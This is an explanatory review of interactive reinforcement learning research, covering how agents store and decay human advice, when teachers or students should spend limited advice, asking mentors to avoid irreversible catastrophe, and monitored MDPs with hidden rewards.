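Suppose a teacher approves two moves that rock the Mountain Car back and forth at the bottom of the valley, because the car needs to build up speed. The task's reward is −1 per step, and each approval adds 1. If the program replays these approvals every time the car makes those moves, each rocking step earns 0, while driving out of the valley earns −1 for every step the teacher has not approved. The best policy is then to stay in the valley forever, even though both approvals were sensible. If the program does not store approvals, the problem disappears once the teacher stops pressing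 the key.

Potential-based shaping is a way to add rewards without this side effect. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and for each move from s to s′ the program adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential Φ is 2 at the bottom of the valley and 5 on the slope. Without the discount factor γ, driving up the slope adds 3 to the reward and rolling back down subtracts 3, so a round trip adds nothing. With discounting, the additions over n steps sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), regardless of the route between them. Bignold and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' proof that additions of this form never change which policy is optimal.

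People's feedback rarely takes this form, because someone who praises a move up the slope won't necessarily punish the move back down by the same amount. Bignold and colleagues solve this by replaying stored evaluations with the falling probability p. As p approaches zero, so does the added reward, and the task's own reward again determines the best policy.

How far p has to fall depends on the task. In the example, with γ = 0.9, rocking forever is worth −10(1 − p), while an escape that takes 20 unapproved steps is worth about −8.8. At p = 80%, rocking is worth −2, so it is still better. Escaping becomes better only when p drops below 12%, which takes 37 episodes under multiplication and 14 under subtraction. If the escape takes 50 steps, p has to fall below about 0.5%, which takes 99 episodes under multiplication and 16 under subtraction. Even a small remaining influence can therefore distort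 the agent's goal if the true reward is distant.

### Mountain Car with and without decay

Bignold and colleagues tested whether decay is necessary by training agents on Mountain Car, divided into 400 states, with a simulated adviser based on the students in their earlier trial. The adviser responded on 47% of steps and was correct 95% of the time. One agent always followed stored advice, while another used probabilistic policy reuse.

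Both agents immediately did better than one with no teacher. But as the first agent stored more wrong advice, it began to do worse and eventually could not build up enough speed to leave the valley. The agent whose reuse probability fell stayed ahead of the other two. A few wrong recommendations can be enough to trap an agent that never stops following them. In the main experiment, an agent with this adviser and a falling p stored about 255 recommendations, of which about 13 would have been wrong.

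Bignold and colleagues then compared agents that stored feedback, with a falling p, and agents that discarded it after one use. The table shows the average number of responses each simulated teacher gave per experiment:

| Teacher | Response rate | Correct | Responses if discarded | Responses if stored | Effect of storing on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect adviser | 100% | 100% | 54,083 | 253 | No difference |
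| Realistic adviser | 47% | 95% | 134,590 | 255 | Much faster |
| Poor adviser | 24% | 47% | 193,170 | 63 | Worse |
| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 100% | 58,355 | 668 | Slightly slower |
| Realistic evaluator | 27% | 48% | 486,503 | 117 | Found the best solution, unlike the agent that discarded feedback |
| Poor evaluator | 13% | 24% | 500,499 | 47 | Neither agent solved the task |

Storing advice helped most when the adviser was accurate but often silent. With the realistic adviser, the agent that stored advice learned almost as fast as an agent with a perfect adviser. With the poor adviser, storing advice did harm because the agent initially followed it on 80% of visits to an advised state, while the agent that did not store advice received it on only 24% of steps.

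The result for the realistic evaluator is surprising because slightly more than half of its feedback was wrong, so the agent could hardly learn from it which moves were good. The agent that stored the labels probably did better than the one that discarded them mainly because it received much less feedback and the influence of each label faded, while the other agent received misleading rewards throughout the experiment.

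The experiment's design partly explains the drop in the number of responses. When the agent stored feedback, a simulated adviser responded at most once to each state, and an evaluator at most once to each action in a state, so an adviser could give at most 400 recommendations. When the agent discarded feedback, the teacher kept responding until the end of the experiment, long after a person would have stopped. The one-response limit also prevented teachers from correcting their mistakes, so the experiment may overstate the harm that stored errors do when the teacher is still available.

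### Advice in the form of rules

A teacher can save more work by giving a rule that covers many states. The rule "if the car is moving right, accelerate right; otherwise, accelerate left" is enough to solve Mountain Car.

Bignold and colleagues store such advice as ripple-down rules, a tree of if–then rules that grows by adding exceptions. The agent shows the teacher its current state and the action it intends to take. If the teacher disagrees, the program also shows the earlier state where the teacher gave the advice behind this action. The teacher then picks a difference between the two states and recommends an action for cases like the new one. For example, a teacher might tell a car to turn left if there is an obstacle on its right. If the car later meets obstacles on both sides, the teacher can add an exception telling it to slow down. The teacher doesn't need to remember or understand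 the rest of the tree.

In the tests, simulated teachers gave advice either for single states or as rules. Some Mountain Car teachers knew what to do in only part of the valley. The table shows how many times each teacher had to respond:

| Task and what the teacher knew | Advice for single states | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, all states | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
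| Mountain Car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, bottom of valley | 45 | 3 |
| Simulated driving, avoiding obstacles | 232 | 2 |

Agents learned about equally well from both kinds of advice. In the driving task, the car earned a reward equal to its speed on each step and lost 100 points for a collision. The teacher gave one rule for turning away from an obstacle on the left and another for an obstacle on the right. These rules reduced collisions but didn't account for speed, and the best route sometimes passed close to an obstacle. Agents with this advice still earned more reward than an agent with no teacher, so advice can be useful at first even if the agent must later stop following it.

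When the Mountain Car teacher knew only the bottom of the valley, the agents ended up with a worse policy than an agent with no teacher. Bignold and colleagues suspect that p fell too slowly, so the agents had not yet learned to ignore advice that was no longer useful. The agents with the other teachers did not have this problem, which suggests that how fast p should fall depends on what the teacher knows.

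Two rules may take more than a hundredth of the effort of 232 recommendations, because a person has to think longer to formulate a rule than to press a key. Bignold and colleagues did not measure this extra time. A mistaken rule also results in wrong advice in every state it covers.

### Extending advice to similar states

A program can also generalise advice without asking the teacher for rules. Generalising is essential when a state consists of continuous measurements, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. In *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2023) group similar states into clusters and store advice for the whole cluster, so the agent can use the same advice in any state in that cluster.

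They used k-means, a standard clustering method, with three clusters for the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole and four for a simulated household robot that had to cross a room. The robot's states were 64 × 64-pixel colour images, so each cluster contained a huge variety of them.

With such broad clusters, old advice quickly becomes unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues started p at 80% and reduced it by 5% every step rather than every episode. If that means five percentage points, p reached zero after 16 steps, while their better Cart-Pole agents kept the pole up for more than 180. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the agent remembers advice for only a few steps because there are so few clusters, and that keeping it longer could produce many wrong suggestions. According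 to their algorithm, the agent also consults its memory only when it would otherwise explore at random, so stored advice never overrides the action it currently estimates to be best.

With a realistic adviser, storing advice raised the average Cart-Pole score only from 178.9 to 183.7, although the agent reached its final level about 100 episodes sooner. The robot's average score rose 37%, from 451 to 616. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) describes the robot as converging only slightly earlier. The advisers responded on about 47% of steps whether or not the agent stored advice, so these experiments did not test whether clustering saves the teacher any work.

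The Cart-Pole agent never needed to use its memory when a perfect adviser responded on every step. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so an adviser who was right 47% of the time was no better than chance. With that adviser, both versions did worse than an agent with no teacher.

### Matching situations with an encoder

Liang and Cruz replace the clusters with an encoder, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. Before the agent starts learning, they train the encoder to predict the actions of a skilled teacher. Situations that call for similar actions then tend to have similar lists.

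When the adviser is silent, the program looks for stored situations whose lists closely match the current one and takes the best matches, up to five. If the task has a few distinct actions, the program chooses the one that most of the matches recommend. If actions are continuous quantities, such as the strength of a push, it averages the recommendations. Averaging can produce an action that no one recommended, since a hard push left and a hard push right average to no push. The program therefore rejects the advice if the recommendations differ too much. Otherwise the agent follows it with a probability that starts at 80% and falls more slowly than in the clustering method.

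The table shows how often agents reused advice. Inverted Pendulum is like Cart-Pole but lets the agent vary the force. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers. In its harder version, the agent cannot observe how fast the body is moving. Liang and Cruz used two types of neural network, LSTM and Mamba, as encoders.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant, speed hidden |
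|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Stored advice was almost useless when an agent could reuse it only in exactly the same state. In the standard Ant task, both encoders reused advice less often than the clustering method, but their agents improved faster early in training. The clustering method had only two clusters for this task, so it could reapply advice for one posture in a very different one. Better matches between states probably helped the encoders' agents more than the amount of reuse did.

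Part of the early gain may come from training the encoder on the teacher's actions, which Liang and Cruz acknowledge gives their method extra information. A household robot's owner might not be able to supply recordings of a teacher's actions.

The early advantage didn't always last. In Inverted Pendulum, the encoder agents' rewards fell later in training, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging unsuitable advice. In the standard Ant task, they tried accepting looser matches. The agent reused advice more often and performed better early on, but it kept following unsuitable advice and never settled on a good policy. Reducing the adviser's accuracy from 100% to 90% also hurt performance, because an encoder can find advice for a similar situation but cannot check whether that advice was correct. Liang and Cruz suggest reducing the reuse probability faster during training, or combining fewer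 stored recommendations.

### What should set the rate of decay?

The simplest way to decay advice is by elapsed time, which ensures that all mistaken advice eventually loses its influence. But time passes whether or not the agent has learned anything. In Bignold and colleagues' method, all stored advice appears to share the same reuse probability, p. Advice that first arrives after 30 episodes would then have only a 17% chance of reuse when p decays by multiplication, and none when it decays by subtraction. The agent would follow a returning teacher's advice when it was given, but mostly ignore it afterwards. Advice for a rarely visited state could also expire before the agent had a chance to use it.

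Knox and Stone's method handles a returning teacher better, because new training raises the teacher's influence again in the states it covers. In one test, the trainer began only after the agent had practised alone for 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of Cart-Pole. These agents still did better than agents with no trainer. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and with only three runs per condition the differences were not statistically significant.

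Another option is to reduce p each time the agent follows a piece of advice. Advice for rare states would then remain available, while bad advice that kept the agent pushing against a wall would fade quickly. If each use multiplied p by 0.95, the chance of another push would fall from 80% to 39% after 14 uses. Correct advice would fade just as fast, but by then the agent would have tried the action many times and could judge it from its own Q-values. None of the experiments in this section tested this approach.

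An agent can also compare its results with and without the old advice. Fernández and Veloso showed why this matters using a robot that had to find a goal in a simulated office. The robot learned much faster than it did from scratch when given an old policy that led to the right room, but more slowly than from scratch when the old policy led somewhere very different.

Their second algorithm, PRQ-Learning, lets the agent find out which policies are useful. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses between its own policy and several old ones. The probability of choosing policy j is

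P(j) = exp(τWⱼ) / Σ exp(τWᵢ)

Here Wⱼ is the average reward the agent has earned with policy j, and τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per episode. Suppose the agent's own policy averages 0.25 and its only old policy averages 0.10. After 100 episodes, the agent chooses its own policy 68% of the time, and after 500 episodes, 98%. If the old policy were better, the agent would increasingly choose that one instead. When none of the old policies were helpful, the robot learned about as well as one that started from scratch and always took the action with the highest Q-value.

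This works for complete policies, but one recommendation among hundreds affects an episode's total reward too little to judge it by. For single recommendations, the agent could compare the Q-value of the advised action with that of its own preferred action, as OHP-RL does to set how much weight a person's takeover gets. To estimate those values accurately, the agent must sometimes try something other than the advised action. Probabilistic policy reuse allows this, because even at the start the agent follows its own policy on 20% of visits to an advised state.

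Knox and Stone also describe a method by Sridharan that gives the teacher more influence when the agent's policy agrees with the model of the teacher's feedback. This reduces the influence of bad advice once the agent has learned a better policy. But an untrained agent will also disagree with good advice, so the teacher may have the least influence early in training, when the agent most needs help.

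Comparing results makes sense only if the task's reward captures what the teacher wants. Otherwise, the agent may abandon advice that its teacher had good reasons for, such as taking the longer route away from the radiation in Krening and Feigh's rescue task.

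## When should the agent seek a response that is limited or costly?

A teacher with limited time has to choose which steps to respond to. In most of the experiments described so far, the teacher chose freely or a simulation picked steps at random. A teacher can instead follow a rule for distributing a fixed number of responses, or the agent can ask for a response when it expects one to be worth the teacher's time.

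### Spending a fixed budget

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) compared ways to use a fixed amount of advice in a full-size version of Pac-Man. The teacher was an agent that had already learned the game, and the student was a new agent that always followed the advice.

Early advising gives advice on every step until the budget runs out. Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters most. The teacher looks up its own Q-values and gives advice only if

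max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in state s, and t is a threshold. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction, and the teacher's Q-values are 900 for going up, 860 for going left and 350 for going down, towards a ghost. The gap is 550. With t = 200, one of the settings Fachantidis and colleagues used, the teacher advises "up". In an empty corridor where the two directions are worth 880 and 800, the gap is only 80, so the teacher stays silent.

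The rule assumes that the student might choose the worst action. If the student was going up anyway, the advice is wasted. Mistake correcting avoids this by having the student announce its intended action first. The teacher then gives advice only if the state is important and that action is a mistake. The teacher can still use advice on small mistakes. If the student intends to go left at the junction, correcting it gains only 40 points.

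A teacher can also learn when to give advice. In one version of Q-Teaching, which Fachantidis and colleagues proposed, the teacher is itself a reinforcement learner. Its reward is the difference between the best and worst Q-values when it gives advice, and zero when it doesn't. An earlier method by Zimmer bases the teacher's reward on the student's results.

The table shows students' average scores over 1,000 training games. The weaker student received 16 simple measurements of the game, and the stronger one received 7 more informative ones.

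| Rule | Student announces its action? | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

Early advising raised the weaker student's score by 29%, and the best rule raised it by 44%, so most of the benefit came from having any advice at all. The stronger student gained little unless the teacher knew what the student was about to do. Its advice budget lasted for 240 games with mistake correcting, 30 with importance advising, and 2 with early advising.

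Importance advising and mistake correcting need a threshold tuned by hand for each student. If the threshold is too low, the teacher may use up its advice budget on states that barely qualify and have none left for more dangerous states later.

The most helpful teachers were not the agents that scored highest on their own. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent keeps following the same policy, but an advised student soon goes back to its own policy. When six trained agents each gave advice on every fourth step, the two most helpful teachers had averaged only 2,608 and 2,493 points playing alone, while the best player had averaged 3,634. These two teachers had the steadiest scores relative to their averages. Among 30 further teachers, steadier players also tended to have better students, but the correlation was modest (−0.3).

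Human teachers can't look up Q-values, so they would have to judge for themselves how much is at stake. These experiments do not show how well people would do that.

### When the student asks

A teacher who decides when to give advice has to watch the student all the time and cannot see what it already knows. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) therefore studies students that ask for advice themselves, which requires them to recognise when they need help.

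One signal is uncertainty. The student's neural network adds random noise to its calculations, and the program measures how much this changes the Q-value of the student's preferred action. Another signal is novelty, which the program measures with two networks that start with different random weights. The first stays fixed, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on states the student has encountered, so the second network's error is small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones. The student asks with a probability equal to this error divided by a threshold, capped at 1. With a threshold of 0.001, an error of 0.0004 gives a 40% chance of asking.

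Both signals fade as the student gains experience, whether or not a teacher was there. A student that practises alone may settle on a poor policy in states it now knows well, and then not ask for advice when a teacher arrives late. Ilhan and colleagues address this with advice novelty, which trains the second network only on states where the student received advice. A state therefore counts as novel until the student has received advice there or in a similar state.

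The first test of the methods used a 9 × 9 grid, where a student had 50 moves to reach a goal without stepping into a pit. The teacher was a program that always gave the next move on the shortest path. With at most 5,000 pieces of advice over 100,000 steps, every method worked reasonably well except asking at random, which was no better than having no teacher. A student that asked at random could not follow the teacher for long enough to reach the goal.

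With a budget of 50,000, early advising did much worse than before. The student spent half its training following advice and gathered too little experience of its own policy. Harnack's robot arms had a similar problem with a teacher who corrected almost every bad move. Students that used uncertainty or novelty to decide when to ask were better at not using advice they didn't need.

In another version of the test, the teacher was available only after 25,000 steps. Ilhan and colleagues report that advice novelty has a significant advantage in cases like this, where students using the other signals tend to ignore the teacher.

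They also used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with other trained agents as teachers. The table shows final scores in two of the five games, for a budget of 50,000 pieces of advice over 1.5 million steps:

| When the student asks | Asterix | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.3 | 54.1 |
| On every step until the budget runs out | 23.7 | 59.8 |
| At random | 16.0 | 86.8 |
| When uncertain | 21.7 | 86.7 |
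| In novel states | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Where advice would be novel | 24.3 | 97.2 |
| (Teacher playing alone) | 29.3 | 81.2 |

Asking early worked almost as well as any other method in Asterix but barely helped in Breakout, while asking at random showed the opposite pattern. The two novelty methods did well in both games. In Breakout, every student that spread out its requests ended up outscoring its teacher.

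### After the budget is spent

Advice can keep helping a student after its last request. The students in these experiments stored their past steps, including advised ones, and trained on them repeatedly. A student can also learn to imitate its teacher, using the answers it has received to predict what the teacher would recommend. Ilhan and colleagues describe an earlier method that imitates and reuses advice so that the student doesn't spend its budget on the same states twice. This method can be combined with any of the rules for when to ask. As with other stored advice, the student needs a way to stop following a mistake it has imitated.

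Fachantidis and colleagues cite a result that a finite amount of advice can help a student reach its eventual policy sooner but cannot improve that policy. Without advice, reaching it may take a very long time. In Ilhan's grid, students without advice still performed poorly after 100,000 steps, so a few thousand pieces of advice determined whether they learned the task in the time available.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

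In a game, asking for feedback at the wrong times only slows learning, but a robot that pushes an object off a table may be unable to continue without help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid such irreversible states, and asks for help if the agent enters one. In a set of continuous control tasks, the algorithm needed less training and fewer interventions than existing methods.

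For more serious mistakes, the agent has to ask beforehand. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't find out which is which by trying one without risking low reward forever.

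Some standard measures of learning miss this failure because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, since no action there would improve its situation. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor, a person or program that, when asked, shows the agent what action it would take. Both start in the same state, and the mentor then chooses its own actions.

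### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates each one's probability as it gains experience. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

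Suppose three models together exceed the 95% level. Plan A would be worth 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which model is true, and plan B would be worth 0.6, 0.5 or 0.5. The agent prefers plan B because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for plan A.

A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it better options. To decide whether to ask, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the score the mentor would get. It then adds a random positive number to its own worst-case score, and lets the mentor act if the mentor's score is still higher. If the mentor's score is 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the chance of asking is 0.3/2, or 15%.

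Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never cause a given kind of event unless the mentor has caused it first, even if the designers cannot describe the event in advance.

The proofs assume that the agent's initial lists of possible worlds and mentor policies include the true ones. These lists can be infinite, but the calculations are then impractical, so the agent is a theoretical ideal.

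Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to let a mentor act instead of waiting for a supervisor to object. Even an attentive supervisor may fail to object because they don't recognise that a sequence of unfamiliar actions is heading for disaster, though they would never have taken those actions themselves.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the lists of possible worlds with an assumption about similarity. On each of T steps, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over the T steps. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

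Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from if mistakes were harmless. For some sets, this also requires that the situations the agent meets have some randomness.
- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

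Under these assumptions, as T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. The agent asks the mentor on randomly chosen steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has recommended that policy's proposed action in a very similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the damage from each one.

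If n numbers describe a situation, the proven limit on the share of steps with a request falls slowly, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit after a million steps is about 10% for n = 1, 25% for n = 2 and 72% for n = 10. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might ask much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a mentor could soon leave.

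Without the second assumption, the agent may have no safe way to ask less. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. With L = 1, no wrong guess carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk. Even so, the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is less than 1 in 10,000, while the mentor is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks on a share of steps that falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

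An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent's average loss of reward per step, compared with the mentor, goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

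These agents are only about as safe as their mentors. The 2024 paper suggests that without a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent at all. The theorems also assume that every request gets an answer, so they do not cover a mentor who is asleep or has left.

### Rewards that exist but may go unseen

A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, can describe a teacher who is sometimes unavailable. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, has states, actions and a reward after every action. A Mon-MDP adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, such as on or off, and its own actions, such as asking to see the reward.

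On each step, the agent takes one action in the environment and one on the monitor. The environment then produces a reward rᴱ and the monitor a reward rᴹ, which is negative if asking has a cost. The agent always sees rᴹ, but it sees either the true value of rᴱ or the symbol ⊥, meaning that the reward is hidden. Its goal is to maximise the expected value of

(r₁ᴱ + r₁ᴹ) + γ(r₂ᴱ + r₂ᴹ) + γ²(r₃ᴱ + r₃ᴹ) + …

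which includes the hidden rewards. As Kazemipour and colleagues explain, when a supervisor leaves, the agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task hasn't changed.

The agent's actions can affect what it sees later, which causes a problem for optimistic exploration, a common method in which the agent starts by assuming that everything it hasn't tried is excellent. If an action's reward is lower than expected, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else. When the reward is hidden, the agent can't find out that an action is worse than it assumed, so it has no reason to lower its estimate.

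Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which has a cost. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1, the button costs 0.2, the large coin is five steps away, and the agent initially believes that each coin is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, its options look like this:

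| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the right coin | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Push the button, then take the right coin | At most 0.76 | At most 0.76 |

The agent goes left, receives 0.1 without seeing it, and still believes that the left coin is worth 1, so it makes the same choice every time. Pushing the button looks like a pure loss, so the agent never pushes it and never learns that it was wrong. The best policy doesn't use the button either, but an optimistic agent has to push it to discover that policy.

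Adding more visible rewards doesn't necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a visible penalty on every empty square, with larger penalties farther from the large coin. An optimistic agent would still take the small coin, because this ends the penalties sooner.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by separating exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. Their program counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. At step t, it finds the least-tried combination, which the agent has tried N times, and calculates

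log t / N

If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent keeps exploring at step 10,000 until it has tried every combination at least 10 times. By step 1 million, this minimum has risen only to 14, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

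The agent learns a separate set of values for reaching each destination, using a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else. It can always see whether it has arrived, so hidden rewards do not affect this learning. In the corridor, the agent would eventually push the button because it had not pushed it often enough, and would then discover what the coins were worth.

Parisi and colleagues tested the method in several grids with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. Some grids also had quicksand, toxic clouds or a current that pushed the agent back. Besides a version in which all rewards were visible, they used five monitors:

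- One hid half of all positive and negative rewards at random.
- One showed the current reward if the agent paid 0.2 to ask.
- One had a button that turned monitoring on, at a cost of 0.2 per step.
- One had several experts the agent could pay to ask, but only one of them, chosen at random, was available at a time.
- One showed rewards only after the agent had completed a sequence of paid actions, and a wrong action sent it back to the start.

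Of the six methods, only the new one found the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every grid and monitor. Pure optimism was the fastest when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but hiding half the rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

The method is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent can get from any state to any other and every reward is visible under some conditions. The agent must also try every action in every state many times, which Plaut and colleagues want to avoid. This suits a simulation, but in a Heaven or Hell problem the agent would eventually choose Hell.

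### When some rewards can never be seen

If even one reward can never be seen, Kazemipour and colleagues call the problem unsolvable, because the agent cannot tell which of several possible tasks it faces. They use a cautious standard first proposed with the original Mon-MDP framework. The agent should assume that every reward it can never see is the lowest possible one, and find the best policy under that assumption. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and the result of going left is always hidden. The cautious choice is to go up, even though going left might lead to a more valuable treasure chest.

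An agent must not become cautious too soon, because a reward it hasn't seen yet may still become visible. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, it treats unseen rewards as the worst possible and tries to earn as much as it can. In "observe" episodes, it goes looking for unseen rewards. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, it uses an optimistic estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed:

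1 − e^(−c/n)

With the constant c set to 3, the estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after 10 and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. If the logarithm is natural, the agent observes in about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 9 of the first 10,000.

One test was a grid with a treasure chest worth 1 point, gold worth 0.1, a snake with a 10-point penalty, and several squares with the same penalty, which the agent could never observe. The agent had to press a button to turn on monitoring, which in the harder version revealed each observable reward only 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest and avoid both the snake and the hidden penalties. The 2024 method kept walking into the hidden penalties because nothing corrected its initial random estimates for those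 squares. Kazemipour and colleagues note that this method would also eventually learn to avoid them if its initial estimates were pessimistic.

Across 48 combinations of environment and monitor, the new algorithm did better than the 2024 method in 43 and about equally well in the other 5. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers told it in advance how the 5% monitor worked. They proved an upper limit on its learning time that is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing a visible reward, so the limit is 20 times as high at 5% as at 100%. They also showed that no algorithm could do much better in this respect.

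### Inferring hidden rewards from visible ones

The two algorithms above treat each state separately, so they can't apply what they learn about one dry plant to another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) used neural networks to predict hidden rewards from visible ones in similar states. In the paper, a simulated robot looked after eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. It gained 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

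In the first test, the robot could see a reward by accepting a penalty of 0.2. The robot that predicted hidden rewards soon stopped doing this and watered the plants correctly. A second robot, which counted hidden rewards as zero, never stopped, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 when it saw the reward and nothing when it didn't. A third robot ignored steps with hidden rewards and learned to accept the penalty only when it watered plants. Treating a missing response as zero can therefore make an agent depend permanently on being monitored.

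In the second test, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room. The robot still watered plants almost equally well in both halves, although the task is unsolvable by the formal definition. An agent that strictly followed the cautious standard would have assumed that watering a plant in the right half was as bad as anything it could do.

Predictions can also be wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half of the room, where watering one carried a hidden 1-point penalty. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants. It could tell the two apart, but it had never seen a penalty for watering a cactus. Plaut's agent would ask its mentor about an unfamiliar situation, but nobody could have answered in that half of the room.

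The last test used a more cautious robot. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the monitored half and unfamiliar plants to the other half, and trained 500 reward models on data from the monitored half. Where the models' predictions differed, the robot was probably in an unfamiliar situation. To update the robot's policy, the program repeatedly drew ten models and used either the most pessimistic one or the average of the five most pessimistic.

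The ordinary robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, as often as it watered familiar ones. The cautious robots watered this kind about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more often than the ordinary robot. The ordinary robot's result for the unfamiliar plant was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.0 waterings. The counts also can't show whether the caution was justified, since an unfamiliar plant might have needed water.

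### How far does a monitor resemble a human teacher?

Unlike a constant response rate L, Mon-MDPs can model a teacher who may be available only in some places or at some times, and an agent that can act to get a response. For example, the monitor's state could record where an expert is, and its cost could represent the expert's time.

In other ways, a monitor is much easier to learn from than a person. The algorithms assume that the monitor is truthful, so every reward it shows is correct and C is effectively 1. Each visible reward arrives on the step it belongs to, whereas people respond late. The agent always knows the monitor's state, but it usually can't see whether a person is tired or distracted. The monitor's rewards keep the same meaning throughout training, while people may stop praising an action once the agent has mastered it. None of the Mon-MDP experiments described here involved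 human teachers.

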